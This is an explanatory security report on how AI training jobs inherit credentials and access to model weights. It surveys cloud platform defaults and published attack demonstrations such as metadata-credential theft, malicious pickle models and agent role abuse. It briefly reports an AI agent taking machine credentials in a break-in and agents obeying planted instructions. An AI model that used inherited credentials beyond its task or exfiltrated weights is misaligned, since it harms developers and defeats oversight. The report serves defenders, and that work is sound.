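# What research code inherits when it runs as a training job: credentials, sandboxes and access to model weights

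## How a training job gets its permissions

AI developers train and test their models on clusters, which are groups of networked machines with graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers generally submit a program, called a job, instead of working on the machines directly. The cluster runs the job once enough machines are free, usually with nobody attending it.

A training job needs access to the systems that store its data, models and results. Those systems decide what to allow based on the job's identity, a name to which an administrator has granted permissions. All the code in the job gets those permissions, regardless of what its author intended. An inherited privilege is a permission that code has only because of the job's identity. At an AI developer, the job's permissions may include reading frontier weights, which are the weights of the company's most capable models, released or not.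 Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A job's reach is everything that its credentials, storage and network connections let it read, change or contact.

The difficulty predates modern AI. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about programs that run with somebody else's authority in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), when many people shared one computer.

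### One evaluation, from submission to results

Suppose a researcher runs a job to measure how well a new model writes software. How the job gets its permissions varies between companies, but two openly documented tools, Hawk and Kinetic, give a fair idea of the steps. Hawk is the evaluation platform of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kinetic sends Python functions to run on Google's cloud hardware.

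The researcher first writes a short configuration file and submits it with one command. In Hawk, the file lists the test tasks, the models and any extra software packages, according to METR's *Running Evaluations*. At this point, all the permissions are the researcher's own, from a personal login. Hawk checks whether the researcher may use each model listed in the file. Kinetic's client checks the researcher's cloud login, then packages the function and the working directory and uploads them, according to Kinetic's *Architecture Overview*. By default, the upload includes any private key files in the directory, though the client prints a warning, according to Kinetic's *Security and Threat Model*.

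A scheduler then finds machines with free GPUs and starts the job there in a container, a packaged set of files and processes. Many clusters use Kubernetes, an open-source system, for this. The job also gets permissions from the machine, separate from the researcher's. In Google's Kubernetes service, containers by default inherit the access scopes of the machine they run on, according to Google's *Run Cloud TPU applications on GKE*. The machine's place in the network also determines which internal addresses the job can contact. An ordinary container shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on that machine, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*.

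Next the platform attaches the job's own identity, normally a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* contrasts these with user accounts, which represent authenticated humans. The job's configuration can name the account; otherwise Kubernetes assigns a default one. An administrator set the account's permissions, perhaps months earlier and for a different program.

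To use an identity, a program needs a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves the identity to another system. By default, Kubernetes places a token for the service account inside the container, where the job's code can read it. Cloud platforms also provide a metadata service, a local network address from which software on a cloud machine fetches its credentials. Code that can reach the address does not need a password. An update to Trinh and Nguyen's *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (2023) reports that an AI agent used the metadata service to get a machine's credentials during a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

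Researchers can also add their own credentials to a job. Hawk users can pass in keys as environment variables, which are named values that any code in the process can read. Hawk has two modes, and in the one called "user credentials", the job also receives the personal access token of whoever launched it, according to METR's *Security*. One process can therefore hold credentials from the researcher, the job identity and the machine at once.

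The platform also attaches mounted storage, which is remote storage that appears to the job as an ordinary folder. Code that opens a file there usually presents no credential of its own, because the right to read came with the mount. The job installs its packages and then reads the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. If the checkpoint sits in a mounted folder, the code simply opens it. If it sits in cloud storage, the code sends a request with the job's credential. Neither route requires the storage system to look up the researcher. (Hawk's own evaluations mostly skip this step, since they send requests to models through a proxy.)

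Finally, the job writes its scores and logs to storage, again under the job identity, and the researcher reads them under a personal login.

### What an access check examines

When a job presents its token to the central Kubernetes server, the server checks the token's signature, start time and expiry time. It also checks that the objects the token refers to still exist and that the token names the right audience, meaning the system that should accept it. If these checks pass, the job can do whatever the account's roles allow, regardless of which code sent the token or why.

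Saltzer and Schroeder described the same arrangement with the word "principal", the entity that a system holds accountable for a computation. The system authenticates a user once, labels the whole computation with the principal's identifier, and consults that label in later checks. Purpose would be hard to add to such a scheme, because a request to read a checkpoint is the same whether the code will go on to test it or steal it. Ray is a popular framework that spreads Python code over many machines, and its *Security* page for users states that Ray doesn't distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's control of a machine, and S3 is Amazon's cloud storage.) In the Hugging Face break-in, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a secondary account, nearly every step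 after the initial entry relied on credentials or permissions that the environment accepted as valid.

Code can present whichever credential works, so permissions from different sources add up. The network can limit them, because a job can't use a valid storage key if it has no route to the storage. Even so, a job can still have more access than the researcher would have alone. METR gives the example of Hawk, a platform that can fetch private code from GitHub on a job's behalf. Anyone who can launch a run can use Hawk to read every private repository that the GitHub connection covers, unless an access rule restricts that repository. A person with no GitHub access to a project may therefore be able to read its code by submitting a job.

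### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard answer to excess permission is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. They did not consider their principles absolute, but thought that a design that violates one may have a problem and should be reviewed by its owners.

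They also saw that one person may need more than one identity. A user who is responsible for valuable information should work as a different principal, one without access to that information, when using the computer for something unrelated. In a modern cluster, a researcher who can read frontier weights would run a plotting script under an identity that can't. METR similarly recommends that Hawk's administrators keep separate day-to-day and administrative identities, because if an administrator launches an evaluation with user credentials, the task code can use the administrator's token to make destructive edits to other people's results.

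Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has. A second classic problem arises when a program has authority from several sources and uses the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

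Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its invoker and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. The code had been correct until someone widened its permissions. Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name an object and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without a token for the billing file could not direct output there.

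A shared evaluation service can fail in the same way if it runs under a powerful service account and loads whatever checkpoint path a user types into the configuration. A researcher with no right to read a certain model can type its path, and the model will load because the storage system checks the service account's permissions, not the researcher's. General research jobs are more exposed in one respect. Hardy's compiler was a legitimate program that a user misdirected, whereas a researcher who submits a job also supplies the code that runs with the job's permissions, and so can use them without misdirecting another program.

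### Code that the researcher did not write

Even an honest researcher writes only a small part of the code that a training job runs. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a borrowed program can use every permission its borrower has and might illicitly copy the data it handles. They saw no practical way to avoid borrowing, because writing or thoroughly auditing every program locally would be "an unbearable economic burden" for most organizations.

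A Hawk job installs its software packages when it starts, after the researcher has submitted it. If the configuration names a code repository without a fixed version, each run installs the latest code on the selected branch, so two runs of the same configuration can execute different code. METR asks users to specify an exact version, and Hawk ignores most releases from public package registries until they are a week old.

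Model files can also carry code. Many Python tools save objects in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include function calls that run when the file loads. A researcher who downloads a pickle model and loads it only to inspect the weights may run a stranger's code with the job's credentials. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading such models safely, cites a report of malicious models on Hugging Face. It also cites work that turns models into malware through TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, so the risk is not limited to pickle.

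Ray and Kinetic, which launch jobs, also use a relative of pickle to send a researcher's function to the cluster. Someone who could write to Kinetic's storage but had no right to start jobs might replace the file containing the function and get their own code executed. To guard against this, Kinetic records a cryptographic hash of the file at submission and checks it before loading. In one of Kinetic's modes, the check does not cover the list of packages to install, so the protection is incomplete.

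Commands from AI agents are the newest kind of code that jobs run. In many evaluations, the model being tested writes commands and the job executes them, so a colleague can't review them when the job is submitted. What a command inherits depends on where it runs. METR keeps the credentials for calling models in a trusted process and runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can access. If a researcher instead lets the agent run commands directly in a training job's main process, the agent has all of the job's permissions.

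### Four cases with the same rights

A malicious insider has a valid account and submits harmful code on purpose. Kinetic's developers state that their tool does not prevent this, because they treat everyone who can submit jobs as trusted. An outsider with a stolen account submits the code under an employee's name and gains that employee's ability to run programs. A stronger login may stop the outsider but not the insider.

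Compromised third-party code can do harm without a dishonest employee or a stolen password. A researcher logs in as usual and submits a normal evaluation, which loads a malicious package or model file. Since the researcher has done nothing wrong, staff vetting doesn't help. Pinning versions and waiting before using new releases reduce the risk.

When an AI agent acts outside its task, there may be no person who intended harm and no malicious file for a scanner to find, because the model writes its commands during the run. The agent may also be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense if it reads instructions planted in a document and follows them with the job's authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of code-scanning tools, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates". This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but the mechanism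 is the one Hardy described.

If the code runs under the same job identity, the storage system receives the same request in all four cases. Limiting what the job can access helps in each case, including those where every employee is honest and every login is genuine.

### Why reading weights matters more than most reading

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and denial of use. A developer with good backups can restore an altered checkpoint, and can restart a cluster that someone has crashed, but can't undo a release in the same way, because revoking a permission stops future reads and doesn't remove existing copies. Saltzer and Schroeder described controlling information after its release as putting "strings" on it, and found that few systems offered this and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

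If someone steals a model's weights, training a successor leaves the stolen model exactly as capable as it was, even if its commercial value falls as better models appear. The owner of some other secrets can make the stolen version worthless by replacing it, as with a password or, in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a tactical plan. A developer that serves a model to customers can also refuse requests and close accounts, but those controls don't apply to someone running their own copy of the weights.

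Large models are somewhat harder to steal because of their size. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that anyone could completely confine a program on a shared machine, since it could signal to the outside by, for instance, varying how often it fetches pages of memory. Such a slow channel might leak a password, but a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which would take about 500 years to send at a thousand bits per second. Over a ten-gigabit network link, it takes under half an hour. A thief therefore needs an ordinary fast outbound connection, so a job's network permissions matter nearly as much as its permission to read the weights.

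## What platform documentation says about default job permissions

Job platform manuals specify which identity a job gets when the user doesn't choose one. Six platforms show the range of defaults: Google's managed training service, Google Batch, Amazon SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning, Kubernetes, and Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on university and research clusters. The manuals are good evidence of the defaults and the available alternatives, but they don't show how AI developers configure their own clusters, where a security team may have tightened a default or a hurried administrator may have loosened it.

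### Which identity a job gets

Google's managed training service, formerly sold as Vertex AI, is now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Researchers submit their code to the service as a "custom job". According to Google Cloud, the code runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, a service account that Google creates and manages, unless the researcher names another account. Each project, which groups a customer's cloud resources, has one such agent, so two researchers working on unrelated models in the same project run their code under the same identity by default.

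Google Batch runs general-purpose jobs on virtual machines. According to Google Cloud's *Control access for a job using a custom service account*, these jobs use the Compute Engine default service account, which Google attaches to every virtual machine in a project unless the user specifies otherwise. A training job may therefore use the same service account as a colleague's web server.

Microsoft's equivalent of a service account is a managed identity, which an administrator can attach to a whole compute cluster. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* gives the order of precedence for the credentials used to read data. Azure first checks the datastore, a saved reference to a storage account. If the datastore holds a key, Azure uses it, even if the researcher asked to use a personal identity. If there is no key and the job doesn't specify an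 identity, the job uses the cluster's managed identity.

Kubernetes groups containers into pods and pods into namespaces, and it creates a separate default service account for each namespace. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, an administrator or the pod's author can keep the account's token out of the pod, and if their settings conflict, the pod's setting takes precedence.

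A request to run a training job on SageMaker, the machine-learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), names an execution role, which is a set of permissions that SageMaker takes on for the job. SageMaker has no default role for training jobs, but when someone creates a role in the web console, the console automatically attaches a ready-made policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, according to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*.

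Unlike all of these, Slurm normally runs a job as the user who submitted it, rather than under a software identity. When a user submits a job, Slurm puts their Unix user and group IDs into a credential, according to the *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's main developer. The machines then start the job's processes as that user.

### What the default identity can do

Google describes its default permissions most bluntly. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* calls the permission to create custom jobs "highly privileged" because such a job "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project. The default role lets a job read, create and delete files in the project's storage, and delete the storage buckets themselves. The job can read and change tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It can also export models, start more custom jobs and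 request access tokens for service accounts, which would let it use the permissions of other identities.

A researcher with no direct access to a bucket can therefore read it by submitting a job. Google's editor role for the platform includes permission to create custom jobs. An administrator may grant that role thinking of it as access to an AI service, without realizing that it also gives access to the project's storage.

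The agent can't read a bucket in another project until an administrator there grants it a role. A developer can therefore keep frontier weights away from default jobs by storing them in a separate project, as long as neither the agent nor any account whose tokens it can request has access to that project.

AWS describes the permissions in AmazonSageMakerFullAccess as "fairly broad", but the policy lets a job read, write and delete files only where the name of the bucket or file contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue". The job can list the contents of every other bucket but not open the files. A checkpoint's safety therefore depends partly on naming, because every job whose role has this policy can read, write and delete files in a bucket named "sagemaker-checkpoints" but does not have that access to a bucket named "checkpoints".

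Administrators who find the ready-made policy too broad can write their own, and AWS offers a sample for training jobs. The sample covers far fewer services, but its first version has a wildcard in place of bucket names, so the job can read and write files in any bucket. AWS then explains that administrators can restrict the policy to specific buckets. An administrator who copies the first version unchanged gives jobs wider access to files than the "full access" policy does.

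In Azure, the cluster's identity has whatever permissions an administrator gives it. For training on private data, Microsoft suggests granting the cluster read access to the storage account, so that "individual data scientists don't need to be granted access". People can then read the data only from a machine on the platform. But data scientists can still read it through the code they run there, which can print the data to a log or copy it elsewhere unless something else prevents it.

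Stored keys widen access further. By default, an Azure workspace (where a team keeps its jobs and data references) uses a shared key for its main storage account. Microsoft warns that anyone who has the key and can reach the account over the network can read the data. When a datastore has stored credentials, even users with only the Reader role in the workspace can retrieve them, according to Microsoft's introduction to data in Azure. If several workspaces share one storage account, an isolation setting can confine each workspace's identity to its own containers. Microsoft leaves this setting off for standalone workspaces, and an administrator can turn it on only when creating the workspace.

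Kubernetes has the narrowest default. If the cluster uses role-based access control, the default account can do little more than look up which kinds of request the central server supports. That restriction covers only Kubernetes itself, so the pod may still have mounted storage or credentials from the cloud machine it runs on. If an administrator adds a permission to the default account to get one program working, every pod in the namespace that doesn't specify an account also gets it.

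A Slurm job can do whatever its owner can do on the shared file system. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Shell and initialization* page, for example, describes jobs that copy files between temporary storage and the user's home or project directories. If a researcher belongs to a Unix group that can read a folder of checkpoints, all of their jobs can read it, including those that only draw graphs. The jobs can also read any passwords and keys saved in the researcher's home directory.

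### Who can choose a different identity

Google and AWS both check whether the person submitting a job may use the identity specified for it. Google requires permission to "act as" the service account. According to AWS's *roleArn*, AWS requires the PassRole permission. Without such checks, anyone who could submit a job could run it under the most privileged account available.

The check is only as strict as the list of roles a person may pass. AWS's sample policy for automated model-building jobs, which AWS presents as a minimum, lets the job pass any role to SageMaker. Code in such a job might be able to pass SageMaker a role with more permissions than its own. Administrators can prevent this by listing the roles the job may pass.

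Kubernetes has no equivalent of PassRole. A pod's author names a service account in one field of the configuration, and the choice is fixed once the pod exists. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can use any service account in that namespace. A team that wants to keep a powerful account away from ordinary jobs therefore has to put it in a separate namespace or add its own admission rules.

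An Azure user can change one setting so that a job reads storage under the user's identity. This works from the command line and the Python toolkit but not from the web interface, and a job can't use both the user's identity and the cluster's. In this mode, Azure also verifies a checksum of the submitted code, to guard against someone altering code that will run with another person's permissions. In Slurm, an ordinary user's job always runs as the user who submitted it.

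### Whether access ends with the job

Kubernetes ties the token's lifetime most closely to the job's. The token is short-lived, and Kubernetes replaces it while the pod runs. When somebody deletes the pod, the central server stops accepting the token 60 seconds after the scheduled deletion time. But an outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept a copy until it expires. A finished pod may also remain undeleted for a while, which delays the central server's cutoff. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire, although the documentation advises against it.

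On the cloud services, the shared identity remains after a job ends, and the next job can use it. Access tokens that code obtains from it expire after a set time, whether or not the job is still running. A saved Azure storage key is worse in this respect because it generally works until someone replaces it.

When a Slurm job reaches its time limit or its owner cancels it, Slurm signals the job's processes to stop. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's system also deletes the job's temporary directory. The user's account and any files the job wrote to the home directory remain, so the user's next job can read those files.

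| Platform | Identity if the user names none | What that identity can do | Who can choose another | After the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google managed training | The project's Custom Code Service Agent | Read, write and delete files in the project's storage; change BigQuery data; request tokens for service accounts | A user with permission to act as the other account | The agent remains; tokens expire on a timer |
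| Google Batch | The Compute Engine default service account | Whatever the project has granted that account | A user with the necessary roles | The account remains; tokens expire on a timer |
| Amazon SageMaker | None; the request names a role | With the console's policy, open files with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in the name and list all buckets | A user with PassRole for the other role | The role remains; temporary credentials expire |
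| Azure Machine Learning | The cluster's managed identity, unless the datastore has a stored key | Whatever an administrator has granted, such as reading a storage account | The submitter, who can switch to a personal identity | The identity remains; stored keys work until replaced |
| Kubernetes | The namespace's default service account | Almost nothing within Kubernetes | Anyone who can create pods in the namespace | The token stops working soon after the pod's deletion, with exceptions for outside services |
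| Slurm | The submitting user's Unix account | Everything the user can do on the shared file system | An administrator | Processes stop; the account and its files remain |

### A person's rights or a shared account's rights

Slurm jobs inherit the permissions of the person who submits them, as do Azure jobs that use the submitter's identity. The main advantage is that submitting a job doesn't give anyone access to files they couldn't already open. Microsoft adds that data scientists can reuse their existing storage permissions, and that storage logs show which identity read the data.

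People accumulate access for many tasks, and each job they run gets all of it. A senior researcher who can read frontier weights passes that access to every job, including experiments that don't need the weights. If a malicious package reads the weights, the logs show the researcher's name.

By default, the other platforms give jobs the permissions of a software identity, which many jobs may share. This can be safer, since an administrator can give the account less access than any employee has. But a shared account tends to need every permission that any of its jobs needs. Suppose ten researchers each use one private bucket. Ten permissions, one per researcher, would be enough. If all their jobs run under one account that can read all ten buckets, every researcher, including the newest, can read all ten through a job, which makes a hundred combinations of person and bucket.

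Shared accounts also make investigation and repair harder. The storage log shows the account, so an investigator has to match its entries with job records to find the person. AWS notes that a change to a role affects every identity that uses it, so removing a permission may break somebody else's work. An administrator who can't tell which job needs a permission has a reason to leave it in place.

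A configuration mistake can make jobs run under a shared account instead of with each user's own permissions. In *slurm srun uid behavior*, a question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, a Slurm user found that jobs ran as an account called "slurm" and not as the person who submitted them. That account belonged to the groups "sudo" and "docker", which on many systems give their members administrator powers. According to the answer, the likely cause was that Slurm's program on each machine ran as "slurm", when it needed to run as root or another account that could switch to the submitting user. The poster noticed because the jobs couldn't open the user's home folder. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a mistake can remove access that a job needs and also add access that it shouldn't have.

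### Why broad defaults exist

Broad default permissions let a new user's first job run without any set-up. A cloud company doesn't know in advance which bucket holds a customer's data or where the code will save its results, but the job will work if the default account can reach the project's usual storage. Google's defaults suggest that this uncertainty matters, because they are narrower for serving a trained model, which is a more predictable task than running a training script. When a customer deploys a model to answer requests, the container's default account has permission to read that model's files, and Google Cloud tells customers not to rely on it for anything else.

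Narrow permissions can also cause a job to fail late. In *Service account error in Vertex AI pipeline while uploading the fine-tuned model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user had followed the instructions to create a service account with two roles. The upload step failed after fine-tuning had finished, because the user lacked permission to act as the account. On a large GPU job, an error like that may waste hours of expensive computing, so a researcher who has met one understandably prefers an account that can do everything.

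The other reason is that research teams reuse the same datasets and base models, and a single grant to a common account covers the whole team, including people who join later. Separate accounts need more administration, and some platforms limit how many a team can have. Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, so a team of fifty couldn't give each member a separate account within one project and region. Google's batch inference reads storage through the shared service agent even when the job has a custom account.

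These arguments support making jobs easy to start more than they support broad access, because a platform could often work out narrower permissions itself. A SageMaker training request already includes the locations of the input data and results, and AWS tells administrators to use those values when they restrict a role. AWS has partly automated this with a function in its Python toolkit that creates a least-privilege role for a training job from a bucket name, though users have to call it explicitly (AWS, *sagemaker.core.helper.iam_role_resolver*). This approach suits jobs that use only the files listed in the request. It is harder to apply to exploratory research, where a script may select which checkpoint to open only after it has started.

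## Attack demonstrations on cloud training services

Security researchers have tested several of these defaults on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's machine-learning services by running their own code in test accounts and recording what it could access. They work for companies that sell security products, and their reports often end by recommending one.

### From one permission to a whole project's storage

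In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak*, which describes two experiments on Google's managed training service, then called Vertex AI.

In the first experiment, the researchers needed only permission to create a custom job. They supplied a container that gave them remote control once the job was running. The job ran in a tenant project, which Google owns and uses to host a customer's workloads. But it ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, the default account for custom jobs, which has permissions in the customer's own project. The researchers fetched that account's credentials from the metadata service.

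With those credentials, the researchers could create storage buckets in the customer's project, read, write to and delete any already there, read all of the project's BigQuery tables, and list its service accounts. They also found details of internal Google repositories in a start-up script on the machine, and downloaded Google container images that their original account couldn't open. They couldn't determine how far this access went.

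Unit 42 reports that Google fixed "these specific issues", but doesn't say what Google changed. The default account still has the broad permissions listed in Google Cloud's documentation. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber took the same account's credentials from a Ray cluster (*Double Agent*, 2026). They could read and write the project's storage and BigQuery data, but the token's limited scope blocked them from using the account's power over other identities.

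### Copying models with read-only access

The second *ModeLeak* experiment began with a model instead of a job. In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker publishes a malicious model, and a data scientist imports it and deploys it to answer requests. The attacker needs no permissions in the project because the data scientist has the necessary ones. The researchers acted as both attacker and data scientist in a test project. When they deployed the altered model, its code ran under a service account that Google uses for prediction containers.

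This account had read-only permissions. The researchers tried and failed to create, update and delete resources and to run commands in other containers. But they could list the tenant project's Kubernetes clusters and the containers in them, including models that other teams had deployed. They also used the account to download the container images of all the project's deployed models.

They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that changes how a base model behaves. Google's console did not let users export these models, but the account could read the adapter files in the tenant project's storage. The researchers confirmed whose models they had by matching ID numbers in the storage paths to models in the customer's registry. An adapter works only with its base model, so if Google keeps the base model private,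 a thief would gain less from the adapter than from a complete set of weights.

Read-only access stops code from altering or deleting a checkpoint, but code that can read the whole file can also copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. Read-only access is therefore a reasonable precaution for files whose main risk is tampering. For weights, it matters more which files an account can read and whether the job can send them elsewhere. Disabling export in the console didn't help, because the account could read the storage directly.

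Unit 42 reports that Google fixed this problem too. But another team member, Hadad (2026, *Pickle in the Middle*), later obtained credentials for a prediction account with the same name and again read other deployments' models, including a complete TensorFlow model with its trained weights. Hadad doesn't explain how this relates to the earlier fix. Google may have closed one route in 2024 without narrowing what the account could read, or a later change may have restored the access.

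Google Cloud does not let customers edit this account's permissions, but they can replace it with a custom service account when they deploy a model. To do so, they must give one of Google's service agents an administrator role over the new account.

### Model files that run code when they load

Hadad needed no permissions in the victim's project, only a separate Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The flaw was in Google's Python toolkit for the service. If a user uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the toolkit used a predictable bucket name. It checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so the upload could go to a bucket the attacker controlled. An automated program then replaced the model file before Google's service read it. In one recorded run, the program finished 1.4 seconds after the upload, and the service read the file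 about a second later.

The replacement was a pickle file containing hidden code. When the victim deployed the model, the serving container loaded the file and ran the code before checking what kind of object it was loading. The code sent out the prediction account's credentials, which gave access to the other models, the names of the BigQuery datasets and tables in the victim's project, and logs from the tenant project.

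The attack worked only if the user hadn't chosen a bucket and the default one didn't yet exist in that region. Hadad reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. Google added random characters to the bucket name on March 31 and an ownership check on April 15, so users need version 1.148.0 of the toolkit or later. Both changes affect where uploads go. Hadad reports no change to what the prediction account can read, so a malicious model that arrives by another route might still reach neighbouring models.

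Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) describes a similar test on Amazon's SageMaker. The researchers put malicious code in a model on Hugging Face and imported the model into SageMaker. Such a model can include a Python file that SageMaker runs automatically when it loads the model. Hugging Face's software has a setting that blocks code supplied with a model, but the setting doesn't control SageMaker's own loading process. A user who turned it on could still run the malicious code while believing that the model was only data.

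### Changing scripts that other accounts run

The code in that model inherited the execution role that SageMaker's quick set-up had created. The role could read and write files in every bucket in the account. Aqua Security used this access to add a backdoor to scripts for AWS Glue, a data-processing service. Glue keeps its scripts in storage and runs them under its own role, so the backdoor could steal that role's credentials the next time a job ran. An identity that can edit a file another identity executes can run code with the other's permissions.

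Aqua Security also outlines a path from Glue to control of the whole AWS account. An attacker would alter the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources, then wait for a privileged employee to deploy one. This path is less certain than the first result because it depends on that deployment.

AWS maintained that its services were operating as expected, but it narrowed the default roles that SageMaker and Glue create. It also emailed affected customers telling them to restrict their existing roles. An account created before the change may therefore still have a broad role if nobody acted on the email.

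Even with the narrower default, a malicious model may still be able to change the Glue scripts that Aqua Security altered. Those scripts were in buckets with names starting "aws-glue-assets", and the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy lets a job write to those buckets. The default role includes that policy, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2025). Aqua Security doesn't report repeating its test after the default changed.

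Software that researchers install themselves can create the same problem. When Ray set up machines on Amazon's cloud, it created a default role with full access to every storage bucket in the account. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua Security when Aqua published its findings.

Orca Security found a comparable path in Azure Machine Learning in 2025. Its researcher created a test user who could read and write a workspace's storage account and do nothing else. The storage contained scripts that Azure ran as part of scheduled jobs. The researcher changed one, and the new code executed on the workspace's machine at the next scheduled run.

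What the code could do then depended on the machine's identity. In one test, the machine had a managed identity with rights over a key vault outside the workspace, and the code read a secret from the vault. In another, single sign-on was on by default, which let the code obtain a token for the machine's creator. The creator owned the Azure subscription, so the researcher could use the token to make the test user an owner too.

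Microsoft considered this intended behaviour, because it treats access to a workspace's storage as equivalent to access to its machines. That rule is coherent if administrators know about it, and Microsoft clarified its documentation. Orca Security objected that the code had reached resources well outside the workspace, so the rule understates what storage access can lead to. Microsoft then largely blocked the attack by making scheduled jobs run a saved snapshot of their code, so editing the stored scripts no longer affects them. It also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how excessive storage permissions could also let an attacker run code in the service's notebooks.

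### Agents that hold the platform's credentials

Cloud companies also host AI agents, and a deployed agent gets an identity much as a training job does. For *Double Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42 researchers used Google's development kit to build an agent with a tool that fetched the credentials of the service agent Google attaches by default. They deployed it on Google's Agent Engine and, with those credentials, could read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

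Unit 42's researchers also downloaded private container images belonging to Google, but they could not open a restricted bucket whose name they had found. The machine's access scopes could have extended to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default the account lacked the separate permissions those services require, so the agent couldn't open anyone's email. Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevented the account from altering the images Google uses in production.

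Shparaga and Hasson had described a closely related attack two months earlier. They started with permission to update an existing agent and hid their code in a currency-conversion tool. Besides the buckets, they could read the agent's chat sessions and stored memories. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts its agents use. Google Cloud now notes that permission to create an agent implies read access to the files in the project's storage. Google also changed its deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work, but the documentation still describes the broad default. Google advises supplying a custom service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Google Cloud has since introduced a separate identity for each agent,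 which other workloads don't share by default.

Google also lets training jobs run under custom accounts, which can have less access than the broad default account. A custom account limits the damage from a malicious package in a job that uses it, but advising researchers to use one doesn't stop an attacker who can submit jobs. The attacker can get the default account by leaving out the line that names a custom one, and doesn't need the extra permission required to act as a custom account. To prevent this, an administrator would also have to restrict the default account or reject jobs that don't name an account.

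Amazon's equivalent for agents is Bedrock AgentCore. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that the service's starter toolkit created a role whose permissions covered every agent in the AWS account. An attacker who controlled one agent could invoke the others and download any container image in the account, including images from unrelated projects. The role also let an agent read and alter other agents' memories if it knew a memory's ID. The ID would be hard to guess, but the researchers found the one they needed in a file inside a downloaded image.

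AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) reproduced the attack and reports that the toolkit was still creating the broad role in June 2026. Torkura works for Mitigant, another security company.

| Experiment | Starting point | Identity the code used | What it reached | Latest reported state |
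|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, Google training job | Permission to create a custom job | Custom Code Service Agent | All the project's buckets and BigQuery tables | Google fixed "specific issues"; the default account is still broad |
| Unit 42, Google deployed model | A user deploys a malicious model | Prediction account, read-only | The project's other deployed models and adapters | Fixed in 2024; similar access found in 2026 |
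| Hadad, Google model upload | The victim's project ID | Prediction account | Other deployments' models; names of BigQuery tables | Upload flaw fixed in April 2026 |
| Unit 42, Google agent | Permission to deploy an agent | The platform's default service agent | Read access to all the project's buckets | Documented default; customers can supply their own account |
| Aqua Security, Amazon SageMaker | A user imports a malicious model | Default execution role | All the account's buckets, including Glue's scripts | Narrower default; customers must fix older roles |
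| Orca Security, Azure Machine Learning | Write access to the workspace's storage | The machine's identity or its creator's | An outside key vault; ownership of the subscription | Scheduled jobs now run a snapshot of the code |
| Unit 42, Amazon AgentCore | Control of one agent | Role created by the starter toolkit | All container images; other agents and their memories | Warning added; toolkit still created the role in June 2026 |

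### How much a test project can prove

Each experiment proves that an attack path existed in one test project at one time. None measures how many customers had the same path open, and Unit 42, Aqua Security, Orca Security and Shparaga and Hasson don't identify any customer harmed this way. Orca Security estimates that at least 33% of Azure customers use Azure Machine Learning, but estimating exposure would require counting the workspaces in which a low-privileged user can edit scripts that run under a powerful identity.

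Google's service agents and AgentCore's automatic role were platform defaults, so other customers who accepted them at the time probably had similar exposure. Orca Security's results depended more on how its test was set up. Its researcher had given the managed identity administrator rights over the outside vault and had created the machine from an account that owned the subscription. An organization whose identities had fewer permissions would have had the same flaw but lost less.

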